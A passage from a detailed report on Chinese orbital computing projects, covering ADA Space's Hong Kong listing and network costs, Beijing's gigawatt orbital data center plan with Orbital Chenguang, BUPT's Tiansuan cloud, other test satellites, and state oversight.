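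This arrangement lets customers pay for the network, but it could leave ADA Space with far fewer than 2,800 satellite computers to rent out. A customer who has bought a satellite may want its computer for their own work, or may count it in their own network, as Dongfang Tiansuan does with Star Era-44. ADA Space would then need an agreement with each owner to use the spare capacity.

### The Hong Kong listing

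ADA Space's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 13 November 2026, after its third application to list. The first expired after six months, and the company renewed it in August 2025, according to Taibo Network's *Guoxing Aerospace's IPO prospectus update* (2025). The company applied again in May 2026 and passed the exchange's hearing on 29 October.

The company offered 30.1 million shares, 5 percent of the total, at between HK$24.90 and HK$33.20. It sold them at the bottom of that range and raised HK$750 million; the top would have raised HK$1 billion. Fees and other costs took HK$98 million, leaving HK$652 million. The price valued the company at about HK$15 billion.

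Demand for ADA Space's shares was sufficient but not strong. According to the company's allotment notice, members of the public applied for 3.43 times the shares set aside for them, and professional investors applied for 1.79 times theirs. The biggest buyer was Ye Guofu, an existing shareholder, who bought almost a quarter of the shares on offer for about HK$176 million. Ye founded Miniso, the retail chain whose name is on one of the October satellites. Existing shareholders and their associates took about 28 percent of the offering, so demand from new investors was weaker than the totals suggest.

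The shares opened at HK$24.44, below the offer price, and had risen to HK$25.26 by midday, according to Bamboo Works' *Adaspace edges up in Hong Kong trading debut*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026), published that evening, gives the last trade as HK$24.60, down 1.2 percent, while Hong Kong's main share index fell 0.5 percent. Investors valued ADA Space at roughly what it had asked.

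ADA Space plans to spend 35.6 percent of the net proceeds on research and development and 24.4 percent on the Shenzhen center. The rest will go to investments and acquisitions, repaying bank loans, and day-to-day expenses. The Shenzhen share is about HK$159 million, roughly a quarter of what the center will cost. The plan has no separate item for building the Star-Compute network, although some of the research money may pay for test satellites.

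### What the network might cost

The published roadmap gives no cost. At the average price in ADA Space's order book, 2,800 satellites would cost roughly 85 billion yuan. At the company's early-2026 margin of 53.3 percent, its direct cost of building them for itself would be about 40 billion yuan. Both figures may exclude launches. Mass production should lower the cost of each satellite, but the 400 training satellites would be much larger than any now on order.

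The net proceeds of the listing are about 570 million yuan, enough for about 19 satellites at the order price or 40 at direct cost. ADA Space had raised 3.55 billion yuan from private investors in April 2026. Together, the two sums equal about 5 percent of the higher cost estimate for the full network and 10 percent of the lower one.

The first 100 satellites look affordable compared with the full 2,800. The remaining 80 of that first 100 would cost ADA Space about 1.1 billion yuan to build, and customers would probably pay for most of them. Expanding from 100 to 2,800 would require either tens of billions of yuan from investors and lenders or buyers for another 2,700 satellites. The company would then have to raise much of that money again every three to five years as the satellites wore out.

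## Orbital Chenguang and Beijing's plan for a gigawatt data center in orbit

The city of Beijing backs a plan to build data centers of about one gigawatt each in orbit by 2035. This is the Chinese project closest to a true orbital data center, because it aims to do computing for people on Earth at the scale of the largest data centers on the ground. Each center would have about four times the computing power of ADA Space's complete network of 2,800 satellites. So far the project has one 400-kilogram test satellite, Chenguang-1 (辰光一号), which reached orbit in July 2026.

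### The institute, the company and the city

The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology leads the project. Its president, Zhang Shancong, is also chairman and chief scientist of Orbital Chenguang (轨道辰光), a company that grew out of the institute in December 2024. The institute organises a consortium of suppliers and research groups, which expanded from 24 to 54 members in its first year, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行* (2026).

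Beijing's science and technology commission and the body that runs the city's Zhongguancun science park announced the plan on 27 November 2025. Tang (2025) reported in *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center* that the park's deputy director, Gong Weimi, promised more support from the city.

The institute controls Orbital Chenguang through other companies and partnerships. Investors who bought shares in April 2026 were already considering a stock-market listing. Under their agreement, summarised in a stock-exchange filing of 4 April 2026, the institute must reorganise or sell its stake if the institute's legal status would prevent a listing.

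The filing came from Shunhao, a listed Shanghai company that then owned 24 percent of Orbital Chenguang. Shunhao makes packaging materials and earns about a third of its revenue from provincial tobacco companies.

### One gigawatt, 16 gigawatts or a megawatt

Published figures for the finished system range from a megawatt to 16 gigawatts. The most detailed account, *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮* in the Shanghai financial newspaper 上海证券报, describes a system of more than one gigawatt in a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometres up, with several data centers of about one gigawatt each. Each center would hold around a million AI chips, which is plausible at a kilowatt per chip.

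Seibo (2025), in *Beijing space lab targets orbital data centers for AI era*, attributes a larger total to the institute, with 16 centers receiving about 16 gigawatts of solar power. Both accounts give the same size for each center. But the plan presented in November 2025 commits the project only to "more than a gigawatt", so 16 gigawatts is better read as a long-term ambition.

Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* gives the target as more than one gigawatt, but then calls the result "megawatt-scale" and says it is expected to surpass all of China's ground data centers. The megawatt figure is almost certainly a mistake. At the efficiency of van Berkel's modern rack, a megawatt supports about 4,200 PFLOPS, while Beijing alone had 82,000 PFLOPS on the ground in mid-2026, according to Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026).

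### Three phases to 2035

In the first phase, which runs to the end of 2027, the institute plans to solve the main power and cooling problems and launch a small constellation to process data from other satellites. Between 2028 and 2030 it wants to learn to assemble structures in orbit, bring its costs close to those of ground data centers and start serving users on Earth. From 2031 to 2035 it would mass-produce modules and dock them together into full-sized centers.

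| Stage | Power | Nominal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chenguang-1, now in orbit | 6 kilowatts at most | 25 POPS (INT4) |
| First constellation, by the end of 2027 | 200 kilowatts | 1,000 POPS |
| Target for 2030 | Not stated | 400,000 PFLOPS |
| One finished center, by 2035 | About 1 gigawatt | Not stated |

The first constellation would take 33 to 40 satellites like Chenguang-1. Zhang's stated priorities for 2027 are a second-generation test satellite and further work on power, cooling and assembly, so the project will probably miss this target.

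The 2030 target of 400,000 PFLOPS is 400 times higher. At the efficiency of van Berkel's rack, it would take about 96 megawatts, compared with 200 kilowatts for the constellation three years earlier. Tang equates the target with the capacity of all China's ground data centers in late 2025. It would equal a much smaller share of China's ground capacity by 2030, since Guangdong province alone plans more than 2.5 million PFLOPS by then, according to Shunhao's filing of 1 December 2026.

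The plan also assumes uninterrupted sunlight, which the chosen orbit does not provide. Cooper and Nikas's method gives up to about 18 minutes of darkness per orbit at 750 kilometres in the worst season. To keep running through an eclipse that long, a one-gigawatt center would need about 300 megawatt-hours from its batteries. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, those batteries would weigh 1,500 tonnes, more than three times as much as the International Space Station. The operator could avoid most of that weight by switching the computers off during eclipses.

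### What the banks have promised

In April 2026, Orbital Chenguang announced 57.7 billion yuan (8.4 billion dollars) in credit lines. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* names twelve banks:

- Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications
- Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, CITIC Bank, China Merchants Bank, China Minsheng Bank, Industrial Bank, Huaxia Bank and China Everbright Bank
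- Bank of Beijing and Bank of Hangzhou

A credit line is the most a bank expects to lend a customer. The customer normally has to apply for each loan, and the bank can examine the project and ask for security before it pays out any money. Some of the 57.7 billion yuan is less certain than an ordinary credit line, because 上海证券报 reports that the total includes letters of intent as well as signed agreements.

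Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) therefore overstates the credit lines by calling them "financing commitments". TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) more accurately notes that the company cannot spend the money immediately.

Only a small part of a credit line may be available at first. In September 2026, two banks agreed credit lines of 10 billion yuan for another planned Chinese constellation, "Space String" (太空之弦), but the first instalment was 1 billion, 第一财经 reported. Orbital Chenguang has not announced a first instalment or any loan.

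Borrowing heavily would also be difficult for a company that is not yet profitable. Interest on the full 57.7 billion yuan would be about 1.7 billion yuan a year at a 3 percent rate. The April share agreement bars the company from using the new investors' money to repay debts unless all shareholders consent.

### How much money the company has received

Orbital Chenguang's share sales have raised roughly 400 million yuan, about 0.7 percent of the value of the credit lines. The first round, in June 2025, brought in at least 140 million yuan, with reported backing from the computer maker Lenovo and the city, according to China in Space's *Potential Space Data Centers Attracts Interest From State and Commercial Enterprises*. In April 2026, investors agreed to pay 170 million yuan for 14.5 percent of the company, which valued it at 1.17 billion yuan.

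Orbital Chenguang held two more funding rounds, in May and June. Four Beijing investment funds bought shares in the May round, and a fund belonging to the internet company Baidu joined the June round. Orbital Chenguang did not disclose the amounts, but they can be estimated from changes in its registered capital, the nominal value of its shares.

In April, investors paid about 126 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. That capital then rose from 9.302 million yuan to 9.541 million, and to 10.018 million by the end of June, according to Shunhao's April filing and 金融界. At the April price, the two increases would have raised about 30 million and 60 million yuan. The price probably stayed the same, since both amounts are so close to round numbers.

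The 57.7 billion yuan is enough for test satellites but not for a data center. Xu Guoguang, chief designer of the Gravity-1 rocket, told Yicai that the launch price on China's mainstream rockets is around 40,000 yuan per kilogram to a 500-kilometre sun-synchronous orbit. At that price, the whole sum would launch about 1,440 tonnes, with nothing left for the spacecraft. Chenguang-1 weighs about 67 kilograms per kilowatt, so 1,440 tonnes of similar satellites would provide only 22 megawatts.

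At the same weight per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data center would weigh 67,000 tonnes and cost 2.7 trillion yuan to launch. If both the weight per kilowatt and the launch price fell by 90 percent, the cost would drop to about 27 billion yuan. The credit lines would then cover the launches for one center, but only with both reductions.

Shunhao's share price is a poor guide to the project's progress. It rose sixfold in 2025 and then fell by half from its January 2026 peak, according to *控股股东两日减持398万股，套现3562万元* (张, 2026). At the April price, Shunhao's stake in Orbital Chenguang was worth about 280 million yuan, only 2 percent of the company's market value in November. Shunhao's controlling shareholder sold nearly 3 percent of the company between 29 October and 10 November, citing its own need for funds.

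### Chenguang-1 in orbit

The institute had planned to launch Chenguang-1 around the end of 2025 or early in 2026. The satellite lifted off from Jiuquan on 24 July 2026, one of five on a Lijian-1 rocket, according to *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026). It is now in a dawn-dusk orbit more than 700 kilometres up.

The satellite carries a server with eight AI chips, which the developers have not named. Its nominal speed is 25 POPS using four-bit integers (INT4). At eight bits it would probably reach about 12 POPS, less than half the speed of ADA Space's Libra 32P, so the comparison with a single ground server is fair. Zhang also said in November 2025 that the computing capacity was "not large" but that the team needed to take a small step first, Tang reported.

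Chenguang-1 is also testing parts for larger spacecraft. Its solar array concentrates sunlight onto the cells, so it needs less cell material for the same power, but such arrays usually need more accurate pointing. A flexible graphene panel radiates the heat. A two-sided panel at room temperature must measure at least 7 square metres to shed 6 kilowatts. The laser terminal came from Laser Starcom (极光星通), the company behind the first two Guangchuan satellites.

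On 27 November 2026, the project announced that Chenguang-1 had completed its planned tests and would now run experiments for outside users, 第一财经 reported. By then, the satellite had run four specialised and two general AI models, for customers including a telecommunications research institute, and had done some training. People's Daily repeated these results on 5 December without adding measurements.

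The tests show that the satellite works, but the developers have not published its sustained speed, its temperatures, the length of its training runs or the size of the models. Without those figures, nobody outside the project can tell how well it works or whether the new solar array and radiator are good enough to build on. Four days after the announcement, Shunhao warned its shareholders that reliability, cooling, power and bandwidth all remained major problems for data centers in space.

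Demand is equally unclear. A city official told Beijing Youth Daily that more than 100 users had access to in-orbit testing, but Beijing's two test platforms had run only ten models between them.

### A few large structures or many small satellites

Orbital Chenguang's few large data centers would consist of many small spacecraft. Tang describes Chenguang-1 as a standard module for the finished center, but a one-gigawatt center would need 167,000 modules of that size, about 60 times as many spacecraft as ADA Space plans.

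The modules will therefore have to be much bigger. A thousand one-megawatt modules would be enough for one center, but by Turyshev's figures each would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels, roughly twice the area of the International Space Station's. To build one center between 2031 and 2035, the operator would have to dock about four modules a week. Astronauts and robotic arms took more than a decade to assemble the space station, so the plan depends on assembly robots far more capable than any that have flown.

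The main benefit of docking would be faster connections between chips. Satellites that fly separately have to exchange data by laser, and van Berkel calculated that these links have far too little capacity for training the largest models. Docked modules could use optical fibre, as ground data centers do. If the connectors worked reliably, an assembled center could train models that ADA Space's separate inference satellites could not.

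Docking does not reduce the solar panel or radiator area needed, because both grow in proportion to the power. Another Chinese company, Zhongke Tiansuan, plans a square kilometre of solar array for just over 100 megawatts, according to Caixin Global (2026). At that ratio, a gigawatt would need nearly 10 square kilometres of solar array, plus more than a square kilometre of radiator.

Concentrating so much power in one place would create problems that small satellites avoid. Delivering a gigawatt at 1,000 volts would take a current of a million amperes, which would require extremely heavy cables. Coolant would also have to flow much farther. Engineers could avoid both problems by giving each module its own solar panels and radiator and connecting the modules only for data. They would still have to keep the radiators from facing one another, since they would absorb each other's heat.

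A few large centers would also be harder for users to reach. A spacecraft at 750 kilometres is above the horizon only for places within about 26 degrees of the point beneath it. At midday in spring or autumn, the day-night line that a dawn-dusk orbit follows is about 50 degrees from Beijing. Centers in that orbit could not serve the city directly at that time, however many there were, so the plan includes a separate relay system. ADA Space would also need relays for its dawn-dusk satellites, but it plans to put other satellites in different orbits, and some of those could pass overhead at midday.

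Debris is a greater danger to a large structure than to a small satellite. In 2009, a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided at about 790 kilometres, within the range of altitudes that Beijing has chosen. A small satellite can move out of the way, and losing one would remove only a tiny part of ADA Space's network. A structure several kilometres across would be hit more often and would be much harder to move.

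Repairs might be easier, however. Robots that can attach a module could also remove one, so the operator could replace old chips and keep the panels and radiators. ADA Space has to replace whole satellites every three to five years. But it can sell each one as soon as it works, while Orbital Chenguang has to develop assembly in orbit before it can offer the fast connections that justify its design.

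## The Tiansuan computing cloud and other Chinese satellites in service or in test

Outside users can already run programs in orbit, though on a far smaller scale than Beijing's gigawatt plan. On 30 August 2026, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) announced that the computing cloud on its Tiansuan constellation had begun regular experimental service.

Several organisations use the name 天算 (*tiansuan*), which means "computing in the sky". Dongfang Tiansuan, which built six of the computers launched in October, and Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan, which plans its own network, are both separate companies in Shanghai.

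### How many satellites Tiansuan has

BUPT planned Tiansuan as a shared laboratory for researchers who could not afford their own satellites. *Tiansuan Constellation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out three stages, with 6, 24 and finally 300 satellites. These can include other organisations' satellites that carry BUPT's equipment, and satellites that only connect to its computing platform through a common interface, so the constellation can grow without a launch.

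This may explain why the published counts differ so much. Science and Technology Daily put the constellation at six satellites in 2025. *China targets new space-based computing network* (Ling, 2026) counted eight launched by late July 2026. Five weeks later, Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) reported 16 satellites and seven ground stations. The count of 16 probably includes satellites that belong to others.

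Xinhua also wrote that BUPT had "deployed" the 16, but some may no longer be in orbit. BUPT-1, whose batteries and processors Li and colleagues measured, was launched in January 2023 and re-entered the atmosphere two years later, according to nanosats.eu's *Beiyou-1 Spacecraft*.

Under the 2021 plan, each of the first three satellites would weigh at most 30 kilograms, have no links to other satellites, and carry a battery of 118 to 236 watt-hours. That is about as much energy as two to four laptop batteries hold. The next three would weigh more than 50 kilograms and have such links.

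### From a user's request to a result

Science and Technology Daily reports that the cloud has three parts. One manages users and their requests, another manages the ground stations, and the third runs programs on the satellites. Together they handle a task from application through deployment, running and monitoring to the return of the result.

To test a 100-megabyte program that finds ships in photographs, for example, a researcher applies online. Scheduling software then looks for a satellite with a suitable processor, enough power and a ground-station pass coming up. A ground station sends the program to the satellite, which runs it when its other work allows, reports on its progress, and sends down the result on a later pass.

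Uploading the program is likely to take the longest. The 2021 plan gave the first three satellites an uplink of 0.1 to 1 megabit per second and a downlink of 100 to 600 megabits per second. Uploading the 100-megabyte program would therefore take between 13 minutes and more than two hours of contact time, and Wang and colleagues expected passes of six to eight minutes. A result of the same size would download in eight seconds or less. The larger satellites in the plan had much faster uplinks, so the wait depends heavily on which satellite the software selects.

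The way BUPT packages the software lets users share the satellites. *Satellite Computing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes BUPT-1 as a "cloud-native" satellite. On the ground, cloud-native programs usually run in containers, which hold everything a program needs and keep it separate from other programs on the same machine. An operator can start, replace or delete one container without affecting the rest. On a satellite, this separation also helps keep a faulty experiment from disturbing the software that points the solar panels.

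According to Global Times' *World's first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026), the automated process reduces the need for one-off manual work. This is the main advance over earlier trials, in which engineers had to prepare each experiment separately.

### What 10 tokens per joule means

BUPT reports that the cloud runs large AI models at 10 tokens per joule on Chinese hardware and software. A watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt processor would produce 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read, and a 100-watt processor would produce 1,000.

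A small satellite can supply this much energy. Li and colleagues report that BUPT-1 is designed to drain its batteries by no more than 30 percent. Draining a 118-watt-hour battery by that much releases about 127,000 joules, enough for 1.3 million tokens, or roughly ten novels. In practice the satellite would get fewer tokens, because the battery also powers everything else on board.

BUPT has not given the size of the model, so it is hard to judge how efficient 10 tokens per joule is. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. The figure would therefore mean 40 billion operations per joule with a two-billion-parameter model, like the one Li and colleagues ran in orbit, and 640 billion with a 32-billion-parameter model. A small model is more likely on satellites like these. For comparison, van Berkel's modern rack has a nominal efficiency of about 4,200 billion operations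 per joule.

It is also unclear whether the figure covers only the chip or the whole computer, and whether it includes the tokens in the user's question, which take less energy to process than those in the answer.

Cooling, rather than energy, may be the main limit on computing in orbit. Wang Shangguang, Tiansuan's chief scientist, told Science and Technology Daily that the experiments had shown cooling to be the core constraint. Wang's team is developing software that assigns work according to temperature, which Wang compares to balancing an electricity grid.

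### What coverage of 10 percent means

BUPT also says the cloud's "service coverage" has passed 10 percent but doesn't define the term. Researchers generally use "coverage" to mean how well satellites can connect with the ground. *On an Ultra-Dense LEO-Satellite-Based Computing Network Constellation Design*, for example, calculates a coverage rate for each region from a model of those connections. If BUPT uses the term this way, the cloud's satellites can connect with about a tenth of the Earth's surface at any moment.

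Simple geometry gives a similar figure. The share of the Earth's surface that one satellite can reach is:

share = (1 − cos λ) / 2

λ is the angle at the Earth's center between the point directly below the satellite and the edge of the area it can reach. For a satellite at 500 kilometres with antennas that work down to 10 degrees above the horizon, λ is about 14 degrees and the share of the Earth's surface within reach is 1.5 percent. Seven satellites with no overlap between their areas would cover 10.5 percent. Ling counted eight satellites, and BUPT-1's re-entry also leaves seven. The match could be a coincidence, since antennas that had to point higher would cover a much smaller area.

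Averaged over the Earth, 10 percent coverage means a satellite is in view for about 2.4 hours a day, in passes of several minutes. Even then, users can use it only if they have a suitable antenna or a connection to one of the seven ground stations, and if the satellite has free processors and power. Guo and colleagues built their simulator because computers and electricity in orbit do not guarantee usable capacity for people on the ground.

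"Coverage" could also mean, for example, the share of time the computers are available. Either way, the cloud suits experiments that can wait for a satellite but not services that must respond immediately.

### Who uses the cloud

More than 100 users have made hundreds of calls to the satellites, an average of only a few each. Their work includes processing large data sets in orbit, storing files across several machines, and testing 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Xinhua reports that more than 60 institutions have taken part in tests in orbit. This is respectable use for a research facility, but far too little to show a market for space computing.

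BUPT says the cloud will help the industry move from delivering hardware to selling a continuous service. Wang wrote more cautiously, in an essay published with the Science and Technology Daily article in March, that space computing has little commercial value now but great strategic value in the long run. No report gives a price for using the cloud.

### The three test satellites of July 2026

The Lijian-1 rocket that launched Orbital Chenguang's test satellite on 24 July also carried two others for testing AI in orbit, Jitian Star A-04 and Gande-1 01. Jitian Star A-04 is the Three-Body satellite that manages its own tasks with an AI model from Zhejiang Lab. Hu and Song call it China's first "embodied AI" satellite. The term usually refers to AI that controls a physical body such as a robot, and here the body is the satellite. The satellite's developers want to test whether its Chinese graphics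 processors work reliably in space before they build a larger network. According to China Youth Daily, the model can also plan tasks for several satellites.

Letting a model control a satellite is riskier than letting it sort photographs, because a wrong command could point the solar panels away from the Sun, while a misread photograph may cause a false alarm. The most useful result would therefore be a record of how often the model's commands were wrong and whether simpler software caught the errors.

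Gande-1 01 looks for tiny pieces of space debris. Its computer has to recognise fragments in images, calculate their paths and add them to a catalogue. This is a good use of in-orbit processing, because most of each image is empty sky and the useful result is a few numbers. But one satellite can observe a fragment only briefly, and predicting a collision days ahead normally takes repeated observations, so more satellites or ground telescopes would have to follow up its detections. Hu and Song do not give the computing power of either satellite.

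### Supercomputing-1 and its neighbour on the rocket

Supercomputing-1 (超智算一号) reached orbit on 20 September 2026. Its developer, the Beijing company Chaozhisuan, also bought the naming rights to the rocket. 第一财经 lists its main equipment as an AI computer and a "4m" visible-light camera. The "4m" is almost certainly the width of ground covered by each pixel, since a four-metre mirror would be larger than the Hubble telescope's. At that resolution the satellite could find large ships, but a car would be about one pixel. The company has not published the computer's speed.

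The satellite analyses its own photographs and sends down only the valuable parts. 上海证券报 reports that this cuts the response time from several hours to minutes.

The volume of data probably does not cause the delay. At four metres per pixel, a photograph of an area 100 kilometres square has 625 million pixels. With three colours at one byte each, the file is 1.9 gigabytes, which a 600-megabit link could send in 25 seconds. As with the fire alerts from the May 2025 satellites, the findings still cannot be sent down until the satellite reaches a ground station, unless another satellite can relay them, and Supercomputing-1 is the first satellite of its network.

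The company plans about 1,000 satellites, according to 快科技's *一箭9星！中科宇航力箭一号遥十八发射成功 超智算一号开启“天感天算”* (2026), which gives no date for completing them. Uko's *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite* (2026) calls the first one "a far cry from an orbital data center", which is fair because it is an imaging satellite with a good computer.

Pengcheng Nanke-1, another satellite on the same rocket, tests a more direct way to deliver results. The 150-kilogram satellite carries a 5G base station, an AI computer and a laser link to the ground with a capacity of 100 gigabits per second. It also carries a 5G core network, the system that connects users and routes their data, which is normally kept on the ground. The computer analyses an image and passes the findings to this network. An engineer at Galaxy Space, the satellite's manufacturer, told 第一财经 that a user with a suitable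 terminal can then read them directly from the satellite, much like a web page.

If this works, firefighters under the satellite's path could get an alert without the delay of going through a ground station. The satellite would have to be overhead, so a practical service would need many more satellites. Pengcheng Laboratory and the Southern University of Science and Technology, both in Shenzhen, will use the satellite for research.

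### Shanghai's two networks

Two large computing networks are planned in Shanghai. Fudan University and the company Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan presented the first, Xingshu ("Star Hub"), on 18 July 2026. It would have about 1,000 satellites and rent out computing power by the hour to governments, researchers and companies in energy, shipping and finance. It would also sell weather forecasts, disaster warnings and inspections of ports and power lines, Ling reports.

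None of the Xingshu satellites had flown by the end of July, according to newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026). The chart lists a planned size of 150, with 1,000 in brackets, which suggests that 150 is a first stage. If the satellites orbit at about 500 kilometres, an average place would have two overhead at any time with 150 in orbit, and about 15 with 1,000. Xingshu would need at least its first stage to offer close to continuous service.

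Dongfang Tiansuan leads the other project, the Pearl constellation, which began on 13 September with 27 partners. The partners include Alibaba Cloud, the chip company Biren and several solar panel makers. The project's long-term goal is a network of about one gigawatt. Under the plan, worldwide computing services would be available by 2030, but Science and Technology Daily does not say that the network would reach a gigawatt by then.

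Star Era-44, the constellation's pilot satellite, was among the eight launched in October. If Dongfang Tiansuan's six computers on board are as efficient as a modern rack on the ground, they draw about 3 kilowatts in total. A gigawatt is more than 300,000 times as much. The next steps are more satellites to test Chinese processors, new power systems and chips that calculate with light.

Dong Chaofeng of Biren, a partner in the project, told 第一财经 that most computers in orbit still work alone, with a single processor card, and that linking them into clusters would take two to three years. That would leave little more than two years at best to build a worldwide network by the end of 2030. Dong also saw no point in running a trillion-parameter model in orbit within three years. His caution carries some weight because Biren would benefit from selling chips for the network.

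Liu Jingjing, Dongfang Tiansuan's chief executive, told the same newspaper that China's ground data centers can still meet demand from AI and that the project's motives are mainly strategic, such as keeping essential services running if ground data centers fail, and reaching oceans, deserts and the poles. A government might pay a high price for such a backup, but Liu's argument gives ordinary customers little reason to choose computing in orbit.

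### Guest computers and 100-kilowatt satellites

Comospace has tested a computer in orbit without building a satellite, by putting it aboard one of the Jilin-1 satellites, a Chinese series that photographs the Earth. The satellite supplies the computer's power and cooling, so this is a cheap way to find out whether chips survive in orbit. But it is a poor test of the large radiators and solar panels that a data center would need. The next step towards a data center would be a satellite built around the computer.

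Many other Chinese satellites now use AI for ordinary missions. China in Space lists three Jilin Gaofen satellites and an infrared one that mark interesting items in their own images, and two radar satellites that use AI to help collect data on chosen places. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's CUHK-1 runs a reduced version of the DeepSeek language model, and its developers want it to process data from other Hong Kong satellites as well.

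At the other extreme, Shanghai Bailing plans satellites of 100 kilowatts each, roughly what the International Space Station's original solar arrays could supply. If all of that power went to processors as efficient as van Berkel's rack, one satellite would have a nominal speed of about 420 PFLOPS, 13 times that of ADA Space's Libra 32P. Ten thousand such satellites would have a combined power of one gigawatt.

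By Turyshev's figures, each satellite would need about 560 square metres of solar panel. ADA Space's Zhao Hongjie told Science and Technology Daily that commercial satellites typically have 30 to 40 square metres and produce only a few kilowatts. A radiator operating at room temperature would need an area of at least 120 square metres. No Chinese computing satellite has yet shown it can unfold structures this large, so a smaller test satellite would be a sensible first step.

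### The sale to Oman

STAR.VISION, a Chinese satellite company, has sold a 20-satellite computing network to Oman Lens. ChinaTechNews reported the deal in November 2026 and called it China's largest commercial satellite export contract, but did not give a price or delivery date. The network's computing power is also unknown.

The deal suggests that foreign buyers will pay for Chinese satellites that process data in orbit. It is weaker evidence of demand for orbital data centers, because the buyer may mainly want images and quick analysis of them. Twenty satellites spread over near-polar orbits at 500 kilometres would put one above Oman for about a fifth of the day, enough for regular imaging but not for a continuous computing service.

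STAR.VISION also plans its own network, OSE. newspace.im lists 252 planned satellites, with 1,000 in brackets, and none in orbit at the end of July.

### The Chinese projects compared

The table separates satellites that have reached orbit from announced targets. Some satellites appear in more than one row because several projects count them. A dash means no figure is known. The last row is a goal of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the main state-owned space company, which says it will build gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space during the 2026–2030 plan period.

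| Project | Owner or leader | In orbit | Stated computing power in orbit | Purpose | Announced target and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-Compute | ADA Space | 20 | About 50 POPS | Image analysis, AI for machines, training | 2,800 satellites before 2035 |
| Three-Body | Zhejiang Lab | 14, of which 12 also count as Star-Compute | 5 POPS for the shared 12 | Research, image analysis | About 1,000 satellites by 2032 |
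| Chenguang | Orbital Chenguang | 1 | 25 POPS (INT4) | Data centers in orbit | About 1 gigawatt per center by 2035 |
| Tiansuan | BUPT | Roughly 7 to 15; counts differ | – | Experiments for outside users | 300 satellites, no date |
| Gande-1 | – | 1 | – | Tracking debris | – |
| Supercomputing-1 | Chaozhisuan | 1 | – | Image analysis | About 1,000 satellites, no date |
| Pengcheng Nanke-1 | Pengcheng Laboratory and partners | 1 | – | Testing 5G and AI together | – |
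| Pearl | Dongfang Tiansuan | 1 pilot, also in Star-Compute | About 2 PFLOPS | Computing for AI services and robots | Worldwide service by 2030; 1 gigawatt, no date |
| Pazhou | Yusuan Xinghe | 2, probably also in Star-Compute | – | Running AI models | 24 satellites |
| Guest computer | Comospace | 1 computer on a Jilin-1 satellite | – | Testing hardware | – |
| Xingshu | Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan and Fudan University | None by July 2026 | None | Computing by the hour, forecasts, monitoring | About 1,000 satellites, no date |
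| 100-kilowatt satellites | Shanghai Bailing | None | None | Large-scale computing | 100 kilowatts per satellite |
| Oman network | Oman Lens, built by STAR.VISION | – | – | In-orbit processing | 20 satellites, no date |
| OSE | STAR.VISION | None by July 2026 | None | Computing network | 252 satellites, then 1,000, no date |
| Gigawatt infrastructure | CASC | None | None | Computing and storage in space | About 1 gigawatt by 2030 |

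## Who directs and pays for space computing in China

Few of these projects could have existed before 2014, when the Chinese government ended its monopoly on the space industry. About 600 commercial space companies have started since then, according to The Wire China's *China's Space Industry*, a guide to the sector's leading figures. They work with state-owned enterprises and use military-run launch sites.

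The state still supervises these companies. In late 2025 it gave the China National Space Administration (CNSA) oversight of commercial space companies, including ADA Space. The agency's head, Shan Zhongde, is also a vice minister of industry and information technology, and an institute under that ministry tested ADA Space's satellites.

An anti-corruption drive has caught two former heads of the China National Space Administration (CNSA), Xu Dazhe and Zhang Kejian. The upheaval could slow official decisions, including the approval a company needs to build a large network.

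### CASC's gigawatt by 2030

CASC, the state-owned company that builds the Long March rockets, has set the most ambitious deadline. China in Space reports that CASC named four focus areas ahead of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. One is gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space, and the others include space tourism and space traffic management. A five-year plan sets national priorities, and state companies then set goals to match. CASC's goal is therefore a company's statement of intent, a much weaker commitment than funding in the state budget.

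CASC has released few details about its plan for a gigawatt of satellites, and the 2030 date is hard to believe. At Chenguang-1's weight per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh 67,000 tonnes. A Long March 5B lifts about 25 tonnes to low orbit, so CASC would need nearly 2,700 launches. Satellites one tenth as heavy would still take about 270, or more than one a week until the end of 2030. CASC may mean only that it will begin building by then.

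Even if completed, CASC's one-gigawatt network would do little to relieve China's power grid. *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation* (Zhang and Li, 2026) cites an official projection that computing will use about 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030, or 6 percent of China's electricity. Running without interruption, the network would supply 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 1 percent of that demand. The same projection shows demand growing by more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the network would offset about a month of growth.

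### The industry ministry and its committee

Zhang and Li report that in April 2026 China's industry ministry promised to back exploratory research on space computing and the orderly growth of the industry. Chinascope's *China Advances “Space Computing” to Support Future AI and Data Needs*, which summarises a People's Daily report, describes the new Space Computing Professional Committee as the country's first collaborative platform for the field.

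Companies and research institutes usually use committees like this to agree on standards. That could help the industry a good deal, since satellites from different makers can share work only if their lasers and software are compatible. But the committee does not buy satellites, and the ministry gave no funding figure in its reported statement.

The central government's power to approve satellites may matter more than its promises of support. The National Development and Reform Commission has approved 60 of ADA Space's planned 2,800 satellites. It could shape the industry by approving some fleets and not others, even if it funded none of them.

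### The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center

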